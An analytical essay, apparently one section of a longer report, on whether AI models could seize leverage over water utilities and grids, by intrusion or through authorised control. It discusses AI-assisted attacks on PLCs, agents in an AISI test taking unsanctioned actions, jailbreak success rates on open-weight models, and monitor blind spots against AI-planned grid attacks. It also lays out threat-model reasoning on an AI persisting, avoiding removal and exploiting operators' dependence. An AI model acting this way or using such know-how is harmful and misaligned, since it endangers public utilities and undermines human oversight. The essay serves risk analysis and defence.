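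*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and EPA, reports that attackers connected to PLCs over the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords. Staff could no longer monitor the equipment and, in some cases, could not control it. Victims reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The harm to each utility depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual operation.

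The attackers locked out the operators but did not necessarily gain control of the water. CISA says changing the addresses disconnected the PLCs, which may have cut off the attackers too. The effects still lasted longer at some utilities than in Braham, and CISA reports that the attacks led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation.

The number of targets was unusual. CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The attackers most often went through a PLC connected directly to a mobile-network modem. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos and helped devise the two-stage model of industrial attacks, told McLaughlin he couldn't recall "this many targets at once with operational impact".

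Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama. The attacks had affected at least 12 states by the time the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published its commentary, *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*. It is unclear whether the same wave reached waterworks in Texas, because the FBI and EPA did not name the states in their notice and McLaughlin does not include Texas among those with outages.

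The attackers' identity is also uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies blame Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the attacks in Minnesota. CSIS says that a group linked to the Guard claimed responsibility, but that the US government had not confirmed it. CSIS considers the attacks opportunistic and the techniques basic. It also says manual operation and backup supplies prevented flooding, although some victims had reported flooding to the FBI.

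Some press coverage connected these attacks with AI. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) discusses the water attacks alongside the AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers. But the FBI and EPA had seen the July methods only on two ranges of Rockwell PLCs, and their notice does not mention AI. The same people may have been behind both campaigns, but the public evidence does not show that AI helped to stop the pump in Braham.

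Sabin also relays a report in *The Telegraph* that hackers backed by Iran broke into a British power plant, leading to a four-day shutdown. The shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply. The public does not know what type of plant it was, which devices the attackers reached, or whether they used AI. It is unclear whether the attackers stopped the plant themselves or staff shut it down as a precaution.

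### What AI added and what weak security supplied

| Case | Known use of AI | Weakness the attackers used | Furthest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | Planning, writing and running tools, spotting the gateway | An office network open to well-known techniques | Failed logins at the gateway |
| Siemens controllers | Writing and improving scripts | Exposed PLCs with default settings or weak authentication | Changes to values stored in PLCs |
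| Iranian-affiliated campaign | None reported | Exposed, badly configured PLCs | Altered programs, disruption and financial loss |
| July water attacks | None reported | Exposed PLCs, some with default passwords | Loss of pressure, flooding, boil-water notices |

All the known physical effects come from the two campaigns in which nobody has reported any use of AI. This means attackers could already interrupt the water supply in many places without AI, as long as utilities left their controllers exposed. It doesn't mean that AI made the other attackers less effective, because the attacker in Monterrey started out looking for data and the attackers in the Siemens case may have been preparing to act later.

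Speed is the best-supported benefit of AI to attackers in these cases. Claude rewrote its tools within hours, and the Siemens attackers could quickly improve scripts that did not work. Experts told Sabin that AI reduces the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses but does not change how hackers get in. Markus Mueller, of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, said attackers might once have had to buy a device or study its manuals before targeting it.

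The evidence that AI added skill is more limited. Claude could identify an industrial gateway when the attacker apparently could not, which would help a hacker who has only worked on office networks. But neither case shows AI supplying the kind of process knowledge that the intruder at the Israeli food producer used to destroy the refrigeration compressors. Laboratory tests suggest newer models could supply some of it, but no published investigation of a utility describes them doing so.

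There is no evidence yet that AI has increased attackers' reach. The widest campaign targeted the waterworks, and the FBI and EPA offer a simpler explanation than AI for how its methods could spread. Outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an approach that worked at one site could work at others. People apparently managed to attack about a hundred systems in a month, which supports the third premise of the irrelevance argument in the case of brief disruption but does not show that anyone could control a hundred plants at once.

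Better security would have stopped much of this activity. In *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the main lesson was to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. A contractor or equipment supplier sometimes creates such a path, so the utility may not know it exists. The password in Monterrey shows how much a basic measure can help against an AI that has only well-known methods.

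### What the public record could be missing

Investigators learned about Claude's role in Monterrey because they recovered the attacker's files. They might not have recognised it from the utility's records alone, since the techniques were well known and investigators cannot always tell from a script who or what wrote it. AI could therefore have been used in the July attacks without leaving any evidence. For the same reason, claims that AI wrote an attacker's tools deserve caution when the people making them do not explain how they know.

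Some AI-assisted attackers may also have access that nobody has detected. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that McLaughlin describes as hiding inside American infrastructure so that it could cause disruption during a conflict. If human attackers can stay hidden for years, AI-assisted ones might too, so the lack of reported intrusions is weak evidence that none have happened.

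The lack of reported physical effects is better evidence that none occurred, at least for large effects. A utility can hide a stolen password more easily than a loss of water, and in July some towns told residents about the problems within days. If AI had helped someone cut off a city's water for a week, people would know about the outage, although they might not know that AI was involved. People could mistake a smaller failure for a broken pump, as they did at first with attacks at two of the plants in earlier years.

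No clearer public case seems to have followed in the autumn. In November the OT Cyber Coalition argued that AI was accelerating threats to industrial controllers, citing CISA's earlier warnings about AI-generated scripts, according to The IT Nerd. But the strongest models had been available for only weeks or months by then. The attackers in Lviv had access for nine months before they turned off the heating, so attackers who gained access with AI in autumn 2026 might not use that access until well into 2027.

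### AI directed by people and AI acting unasked

A person directs an intrusion when they decide to attack a system and use AI to help. An AI acts unasked when it breaks into, or tries to break into, a system that nobody told it to attack. The difference matters because the argument that authorisation is irrelevant is often about an AI pursuing its own aims, but people directed the known intrusions at utilities.

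People directed the Monterrey intrusion, although Claude chose the gateway from what it found, so the case is better evidence of how AI can help an attacker than of what AI would do alone. An AI that picks out valuable targets can lead people into attacks they had not planned, even if it has no goal involving the water supply.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This is the clearest evidence of AI acting without being asked, but the incident did not involve industrial plants, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

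AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, so the rate of 10 in 122 is weak evidence about ordinary use. The agents showed that an AI can attack outsiders without being told to, but they were trying to complete a task AISI had set them and gave no sign of wanting lasting power over infrastructure.

An AI that attacked a utility without being asked would also lack some of the help Claude had in Monterrey. There, a person chose the victim, already had access to the office network when the search for information began, and supplied the accounts through which the models ran. The AI would have to do all of this itself, and keep whoever was running it from shutting it off.

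## Whether safeguards and defences can close the intrusion route

The argument that authorisation is irrelevant assumes that an AI without permission to run a waterworks could break in anyway. This is realistic today at plants with exposed controllers, but the route need not stay open. Developers can try to stop their models from hacking, and utilities can try to catch the models that do. Engineers can also design a plant so that an intruder who reaches the controls can do little damage. The better these measures work, the more it matters whether operators give an AI permission to run the plant.

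### Limits on the models

AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and many run separate filters to detect misuse. They can also restrict who uses a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. These safeguards are strongest when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can monitor users and ban those who misuse the model.

Open-weight models are much harder to restrict. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its users or withdraw it. People who have the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI did not need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when the testers repeated the request a few times.

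Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but others have found similar weaknesses in open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

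Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The attacker in Monterrey got Claude to do most of the technical work.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, whose weights it planned to publish. An attacker who removed the model's refusals would not restore the lost ability, but might restore some of it with further training.

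These limits are mainly meant to stop people from misusing AI. An AI with aims of its own might ignore its training to refuse, but the developer's monitoring could still catch it. If the AI copied itself to other computers, as Karnofsky imagined, it would escape that monitoring.

### How long restricted access lasts

Restricting the best models protects plants only until attackers can download something comparable. AISI estimated how long that takes by comparing open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research organisation Epoch AI puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

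The lag can look longer on harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Moonshot's July model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did not run code of its choosing on any of the 41 browser flaws in *ExploitBench*, while the best models did so on about 20.

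Only two months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Five months before that report, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model with that ability. Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some multistage attacks, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

The five-month lag helps organisations that can act quickly, such as software companies, but many plants can't. Organisations in Project Glasswing used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A small waterworks might spend those five months getting a budget approved for a new firewall.

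GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed models, one of them will match it between January and April 2027. This could take longer, because AISI warns that it cannot tell from its measurements whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps closed models made in 2026. Attackers would not need much money to use such a model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was the weakest of these models.

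### What happens when defenders respond

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which had ordinary hacking tools and an entry point but no map of the network. It attacked each network first without opposition and then against defenders that could read security logs, change passwords, block connections and isolate machines.

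In one set of tests, the attacker had an hour to collect hidden pieces of text, called flags, from networks of 6 and 30 computers. Without opposition, it got all 6 flags on the small network and 20 of 30 on the larger one. A defender on a single machine made little difference, because the attacker usually found another machine with the same weakness. When one defender had full access to every computer, the attacker got no flags on either network. The defender's model usage cost less than $3 each time.

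The result on the larger network is less impressive than it sounds, because the defender blocked connections so broadly that nobody could reach any of the servers. At a waterworks, that could cut operators off from their own pumps, as attackers did in several American towns in July.

The researchers then used two more realistic exercises from a company that trains military and government teams. They also tried a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, which an organisation can run on its own premises.

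| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Computers taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Health provider and government agency | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16, including extra machines outside the original 15 |
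| Health provider and government agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Health provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the technology company's network, Opus 4.6 changed the administrators' passwords but left factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found a new password in the records of the defender's commands, and took over the network. The smaller model did worse, locking itself out after four hours. On the other network, Opus 4.6 shut the attacker out within 48 minutes, and six more hours of attempts failed. Alias2-mini also succeeded there, mostly because strong passwords and login limits were already in place.

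Active defence can therefore change the outcome completely, but one forgotten password can defeat it. The defenders had a 30-minute head start, a full map and administrators' passwords. This is not unfair, because a utility that already ran such an agent would have the same advantages. However, each defended exercise has only one result per defending model, and all the networks were office systems. The lead researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software and alias2-mini.

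The attacker is also much weaker than the models that took over AISI's Zero Energy network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that progress in AI strengthens both attackers and defenders. This holds only if the defender can get a model about as good as the attacker's and has someone who knows how to use it.

### Monitoring a power grid

Defenders can respond only to attacks they detect. *GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2026) tested whether monitoring software would detect AI-planned attacks on a small model of a power grid. Real Siemens controllers ran the model's simulated solar, wind and battery plants, which exchanged readings and commands with a control centre.

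For each attack, an AI agent received an unsafe state to aim for, such as false readings at the control centre. It looked up recent readings and chose which values to alter and by how much. Other programs then changed the messages as they crossed the network. Four AI models planned 436 attacks in about 24 hours of recordings, and in 212 of those attacks two or more attacking programs worked together.

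A commercial monitor flagged an average of 33.1% of the attackers' connections, and Zeek, a free monitor, flagged about 30%. Both looked for new connections and protocols rather than implausible values, so a false battery reading could pass unnoticed if it arrived over a familiar connection and protocol. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most successful attacker, reaching its goal in 77.9% of attacks in one session and 84.8% in another. The other models succeeded in 25.9% to 53.4% of attacks.

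An attack can involve several connections, and a single alert may be enough to send an engineer to look, so the share of attacks that go undetected could be lower than two thirds. The success rates are also weak evidence of physical harm, because another AI model decided whether an attack had worked by checking whether the data looked altered.

The researchers gave the attackers a lot of help. They assumed someone had already plugged a device into the network at a remote site, and they supplied the list of signals and their meanings. They also assumed the attacker could connect during maintenance, when the commercial monitor treats all traffic as normal. The study is better evidence of a blind spot in common monitors than of an AI's ability to attack a grid from outside.

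Many plants lack even this much monitoring. Dragos reports that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. Its chief executive, Lee (2026), warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving their ability to see what happens inside their plants. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the Karlsruhe results also suggest that plants need it.

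### Slow repairs

Engineers have to check that a PLC's new software works with the rest of the plant before they install it. A waterworks with one main pump might then wait months for a convenient time to stop the pump and install the update. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that operators cannot easily replace many old systems, and that isolating some of them from the network would cause serious operational problems.

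AI finds more flaws, which means more fixes to a plant's computers for staff who may already be years behind. For each fix, they also have to decide whether to interrupt the process.

AI also helps attackers exploit the delay. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the AI model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws and built attacks that worked on six recent versions. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing and could steal passwords saved in the browser of anyone who opened a malicious web page. On an engineer's laptop, those might include the password for logging in to a plant.

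If an open-weight model can exploit a flaw before Firefox users get the fix, a plant that updates once a year is much more exposed. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that AI makes it worthwhile to study a manufacturer's update even to attack a single site, since the work might take "$3 and three minutes". Those figures are illustrative, and Forescout's work on a single PLC took far longer and cost far more.

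The backlog matters less for controllers that obey any correctly formed command than for the machines in front of them, such as firewalls, remote-login servers and engineers' laptops. A utility can often update those machines without stopping the pumps, so it can make the most useful fixes first.

### Limits that hold after a break-in

Some safeguards work even if an intruder gets in. For example, an engineer could put a float switch near the top of the town's water tank and wire it directly into the pump's power supply. When the water reached the switch, the pump would stop, whatever the PLC commanded. No message can switch off a hard-wired interlock like this, so an AI would need somebody at the site to tamper with it.

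Other limits depend more on how engineers have set them up, and some restrain an authorised AI as well as an intruder.

| Measure | Against an intruding AI | Against an authorised AI |
|---|---|---|
| One-way data link out of the plant | Blocks commands through that link, but not through other connections | Restrains an AI that only gives advice, but an AI that changes set points needs a way in |
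| Hard-wired interlock | Prevents the specific actions it covers | Equally effective |
| Independent safety system | Shuts the process down at its limits | Equally effective if the AI cannot reach or reprogram it |
| Limits in the PLC on values that users can change remotely | Work until the intruder changes the PLC's program | Work unless the AI may rewrite the program |
| Human approval of each command | Little use if the intruder can send commands directly | Restrains the AI as long as staff check properly |

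The NSA recommends human approval for critical decisions. Such approval mainly restrains AI that the operators themselves have installed, while a well-designed interlock also works against an intruder.

Protection systems are safest when nobody can reach them over the network. Attackers could reach them in the Iranian-affiliated campaign and the Triton attack. An authorised AI could also weaken these systems, and CISA and its partners list "safety-process bypasses" among the risks of using AI in plants.

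Interlocks and safety systems are better at preventing lasting damage than at preventing brief disruption. They often work by stopping the equipment, so an attacker who only wants to cut off the water might trigger one on purpose. They also cover only dangers that engineers foresaw, and the same was true of the automatic protection in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. However, that protection was part of the PLC's program, and no published test seems to have measured how AI agents fare against hard-wired interlocks.

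These limits apply to both kinds of AI, so they reduce what an AI could gain from either permission or intrusion. A utility with good interlocks faces less risk both from letting an AI run the pumps and from another AI breaking in.

### Who is getting help

On 17 November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition published 18 recommendations for the US Congress and administration, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The recommendations cover basic security, AI defences for plants, and keeping services running during a disruption. According to The IT Nerd, the coalition wants stricter design requirements, protection for equipment that nobody can patch, and more money for poorly funded operators. Strand called the advice good but said plants needed it 15 or 20 years ago and that such reports rarely give operators a realistic way to follow it.

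Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that the coalition had already asked CISA in October to set binding rules for OT that federal agencies own. Those agencies use more than 8,000 buildings with their own power, heating and water controls, but the rules would not apply to a town's waterworks.

In response to the summer's water attacks, two senators proposed a Water Cyber Shield Act, which would give the Environmental Protection Agency more money and tools for security assessments, according to TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*. Teale (2026), in *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*, describes other state and federal funding proposals and experts' warnings that water systems were still vulnerable. Local leaders also asked Congress for help, but St. George (2026), in *Cyberattacks on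 US water systems raise alarms*, reports that a federal fix faced obstacles.

Even after an assessment finds that its controller is exposed, a small town like Braham still needs someone to fix it. Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky come closer to meeting this need in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), which proposes a five-part federal plan that includes hands-on help for smaller utilities. Without such help, AI defences could widen the gap between large and small utilities, since a utility with no security staff has nobody to supervise the AI. All these proposals are American, so they would do little directly for utilities elsewhere.

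### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

The evidence suggests that attackers will have the advantage at poorly defended plants for the next year or two. Open-weight models are catching up within months, while many plants need years to replace equipment or redesign a network. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November fits that warning.

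It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders have the advantage at a well-defended plant. Active defence stopped a capable AI in some tests, but no published test has tried the strongest models against a defended industrial network. A good result for defenders against Opus 4.6 may therefore not carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Defenders could gain the advantage over a decade or more because they own the equipment. They can decide what to connect, and a hard-wired interlock fitted this year should still work against a much more capable model in 2036. The number of plants that benefit will depend mainly on money, because owners rarely replace industrial equipment early. But they can take an existing controller off the internet or change its default password now.

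## Whether control gained by intrusion is worth as much as authorised control

An AI that could break into a town's waterworks whenever it liked might still do better with permission to run the pumps. An intruder has to hide, can lose access when somebody changes a password, and faces staff who want it gone. An AI that the utility installed can work openly, and engineers will repair its connection if it fails. If these differences are large, authorised control is still valuable to an AI that seeks leverage, even when intrusion is easy.

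### How long an intruder can stay

Volt Typhoon, the China-linked group that US officials suspect of preparing to disrupt infrastructure during a conflict, is the best evidence that intruders can keep access for years. In 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reported that the group had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, describe a continuing campaign that began in mid-2021, so some of this access seems to be older than the campaign as they define it.

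The group stayed hidden largely by doing very little. It logged in with stolen passwords, used software already on the victims' computers, and may sometimes have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. After exploring a network, it was mostly inactive. It still had to maintain its access, because passwords change. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

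Most of Volt Typhoon's access was to office computers, not control of equipment. CISA describes one confirmed case in which the group reached a control system and could have moved on to another. The group seems to have kept its access by leaving equipment alone. The AI at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant has run for about as long with its operators' full knowledge, and it was controlling a process throughout.

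A long stay in a utility's network may not give intruders control of its equipment. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, Volt Typhoon entered the network of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small utility in Massachusetts, through a firewall flaw that was already a year old and remained undetected for over 300 days. The divisions between the utility's networks kept the intruders out of its operational technology (OT). The title of SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* therefore suggests more than they achieved.

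The intruders collected information about the utility's control systems. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid* reports activity close to the OT network. The utility then removed the intruders and rearranged its network to remove any advantage they had gained, so after nearly a year of access they were left with little they could use. The utility was already installing Dragos's monitoring software when the intrusion came to light, and the intruders might have stayed much longer at a utility without such plans.

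Experts disagree about how successful Volt Typhoon has been overall. The Record's *NSA* reports that in July 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA said the group had wanted to stay quietly in American networks for a very long time and had "really failed". She argued that publicity had helped utilities find the group and forced it to start again.

Later findings make this look too optimistic. *Silent Train* (2026), by security researchers at the telecoms company Lumen, describes a hidden network that Volt Typhoon has used since November 2023, shortly before the US government began dismantling the group's previous one. The group takes over home routers and other devices, links them into a chain that disguises where an attack comes from, and cleans up afterwards. The lead researcher told Kapko, in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (2026), that the group could build a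 new chain in less than two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average.

Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy organisations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say the operation also affected utilities and Energy Department facilities. Walter may still have been right that the attackers lost many individual footholds. An attacker can keep access to a country's infrastructure for years while losing it at one organisation after another, provided it keeps breaking into new ones. Copies of an AI might do this tirelessly, but replacing lost sites is less useful for controlling a particular waterworks than never losing access to it.

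### What discovery costs

Unlike an intruder, an authorised AI doesn't have to hide its presence, only its purpose. A change to the tank's upper set point at three in the morning is suspicious if it comes from an unknown laptop, but if the utility's own AI makes it, staff may assume that electricity was cheap. The authorised AI also has a disadvantage, because everyone knows where it is and good logs would show which commands it gave.

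An intruder also risks losing its access each time it uses it. *Refrigeration Controller Hack Spoils Food Across European Supermarkets* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 11 October 2026 attackers set fridges and freezers in hundreds of supermarkets to defrost. Many of the controllers were made by the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. Within four days, the number of internet-reachable Danfoss controllers in France had fallen by 71% (Poireault, 2026, *France*). That left far fewer targets there for the attackers or anyone else attempting the same thing.

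Jyllands-Posten's *Danfoss er igen involveret i cyberangreb* (2026) reports that three weeks later a similar attack hit at least 17 Dutch companies and shops in Sweden, Ireland, Belgium and Luxembourg. When intruders use their access at one site, that site can respond by closing the route they took, but the same route can stay open elsewhere.

An intruder faces a similar problem when it makes threats. To hold a city's water to ransom, an AI would have to convince people that it could cut the supply, and any convincing proof would start a search for it. An authorised AI would not need to prove this, because the operators already know that it runs the pumps. It can also withhold a service just by ceasing to work, which an intruder can do only if the plant has come to depend on it.

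### Reliability and removal

An intruder's access depends on things that staff may change for unrelated reasons. An engineer might replace the laptop the AI uses to reach the plant, or a contractor might close an old remote login. Getting in is also only part of the work, and even the best model in Zhou and colleagues' tests could not always repeat a success. An authorised AI normally has a supported connection, accurate labels for its readings, and someone to call when a sensor breaks.

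However, an AI can lose authorised control for ordinary commercial reasons. The utility may change its supplier, or the supplier may replace the model with a newer one. A different AI would then run the pumps, and the first AI's plan to misuse them would end unless its successor had the same aims.

An authorised AI is technically simpler to remove than an intruder, since the operator knows which connection to unplug. To remove an intruder, staff may have to find every foothold, change every password and redesign part of the network, as Littleton did. The main difficulty with removing an authorised AI is that the plant then has to run without it. By ENEOS's own figures, returning to manual control would raise its steam use by around two thirds, which the company could probably bear for a while. A waterworks that had let its experienced operators go might have no one able to balance its pumps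 through a hot summer.

This dependence could affect decisions long before an emergency. Staff who suspect an intruder have every reason to disconnect it on weak evidence, but if they suspect the AI that runs the plant, they may wait for better proof, because disconnecting it would certainly disrupt the plant and the danger is only possible. An AI that seeks leverage would benefit from the delay without having to threaten anyone. Nobody seems to have measured how long operators would hesitate, and existing deployments are mostly specialised controllers with conventional automation as a backup, so this is more a reasonable worry than an observed effect.

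Manual operation limits both kinds of control, because staff who can run the pumps by hand can do without a hijacked controller or a misbehaving AI. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) describes a shift in US government strategy from preventing attacks to recovering from them, which may make manual operation more important there. But the SANS Institute's survey suggests that few organisations could operate manually for more than two days.

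### A model of one site

A simple model helps show when permission makes a difference. Suppose an AI wants to misuse a waterworks. If the utility installed no AI, the AI could break in with probability *p*. If the utility installed this AI, the AI could misuse its authorised control with probability *a*, despite any limits and supervision. If that failed, it could still try to break in, with a probability of success *p′* that may be higher than *p* because of the connections and data it gained from being installed.

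With the AI installed, both routes fail with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *p′*), provided that the two outcomes are independent. The AI therefore gets control with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *p′*). Subtracting what it could have done anyway gives the amount that granting control adds:

[1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *p′*)] − *p*

The same quantity equals *a*(1 − *p′*) + (*p′* − *p*). The first term is the chance that misuse works and intrusion would have failed, and the second is the increase in the chance that intrusion succeeds. When *p′* is close to 1, the first term is small, and authorised control adds little.

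This treats the two kinds of control as equally useful. To drop that assumption, let *v* be the value of control gained by intrusion as a share of the value of authorised control. The added value is then *a*(1 − *vp′*) + *v*(*p′* − *p*). The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for any plant.

| *a* | *p* | *p′* | *v* | Value without authorisation | Value with authorisation | Added |
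|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

In the first row, intrusion is hard, so most of the AI's chance of success comes from permission. In the second, intrusion is nearly certain to succeed, so permission hardly matters, as expected under the irrelevance argument. In the third, restricting the AI more tightly lowers *a* from 0.5 to 0.1, which removes about three quarters of the added risk.

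The last row counts most against the irrelevance argument. Intrusion is as easy as in the second row, but the control it gains is worth only a fifth as much as authorised control, perhaps because staff usually end it within hours. In that case, permission adds 0.41. An AI's skill at breaking in can make authorised control irrelevant only if the control it gains is also worth nearly as much as what an operator could have granted.

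The two routes are probably not independent, because staff who caught an AI misusing its control would be on guard against a break-in. The formula may therefore overstate the chance that at least one route works. The probability *a* applies only if the AI seeking leverage is the one the utility installs, or can influence that one. If the utility installs a different, trustworthy AI, the AI seeking leverage gains only the difference between *p* and *p′*.

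### From one waterworks to twenty

To have leverage over a region, an AI would need to control many sites at once. Suppose it needs at least 10 of 20 waterworks, and success at one doesn't affect its chances at the others. Its chance of controlling enough waterworks then rises steeply with its chance of success at each one.

| Chance at each site | Chance of holding at least 10 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 5% |
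| 0.4 | About 24% |
| 0.5 | About 59% |
| 0.8 | Over 99% |

Now suppose that all 20 utilities let one AI platform run their pumps, and that the AI can misuse the platform with probability 0.3. It gets all 20 sites or none, so it has a 30% chance of controlling at least 10. That is about six times its chance if it had to break into each site separately with the same probability of success. If the platform's probability stayed at 0.3 but the AI could break into each site with probability 0.8, separate intrusions would be far better. The two routes are about equal when the probability at each site is slightly above 0.4.

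These figures count the sites that the AI holds at the same time, so losses matter as much as successes. If it gets into each waterworks with probability 0.8, but staff remove it from half of those sites within a week, its chance of still holding any given site falls to 0.4. Its chance of holding at least 10 falls from over 99% to about 24%. A modest ability to evict intruders across many utilities can therefore prevent an AI from keeping control of a region, even if most of its break-ins succeed.

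### Shared flaws and shared platforms

Real sites are rarely independent, because many share the same equipment and default passwords. If a single flaw gave the AI all 20 waterworks with probability 0.3 and none otherwise, its chance of holding at least 10 would be 30%, the same as with the authorised platform. If there were a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that opened all 20, and the AI otherwise made independent attempts at 0.3 each, the figure would rise from about 5% to about 14%. When intrusion is already likely, a shared flaw lowers the chance. At a probability of 0.8, the AI would have an 80% chance of holding at least 10 if one flaw decided all 20, compared with over 99% if the attempts were independent.

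A shared weakness can expose many sites to intrusion, as the attacks on French supermarkets show. B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026) reports that they affected at least 300 shops in one French group, 100 in another and several in a third. Danfoss said that most of its affected systems were older products and that the attack had not affected its own network. The attackers apparently gained access to hundreds of sites without going through the manufacturer. Poireault's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (2026) reports that at least two of the affected shops used controllers from another maker, Dixell. The weakness may therefore have been partly in how shops connected their equipment.

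A fridge is much simpler than a waterworks, and raising its temperature does harm in almost any shop, so the attackers needed little knowledge of each site. Switching off a pump would also require little knowledge, but holding twenty different water systems at chosen levels would require more.

Fleet platforms give one login control over many sites. Solar panels need inverters to convert their current into the form the grid uses, and manufacturers commonly let owners and installers manage inverters through a cloud service. Some companies run thousands of home batteries as a group, charging them when electricity is cheap. An AI authorised to run such a platform would control the whole fleet without having to learn about each house.

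An intruder could have the same advantage. *Sans mot de passe ni alerte* (Guyot, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a flaw in iSolarCloud, the cloud service of the Chinese manufacturer Sungrow, may have exposed 470,000 solar installations in Europe to remote commands. *Sungrow-Cloud* (Jendrischik, 2026) traces the flaw, which Sungrow has since fixed, to a login error that allowed access to administrators' accounts. The installations would not necessarily all have obeyed an intruder's commands, but the number gives an idea of how many an intruder could reach through one mistake in a shared platform.

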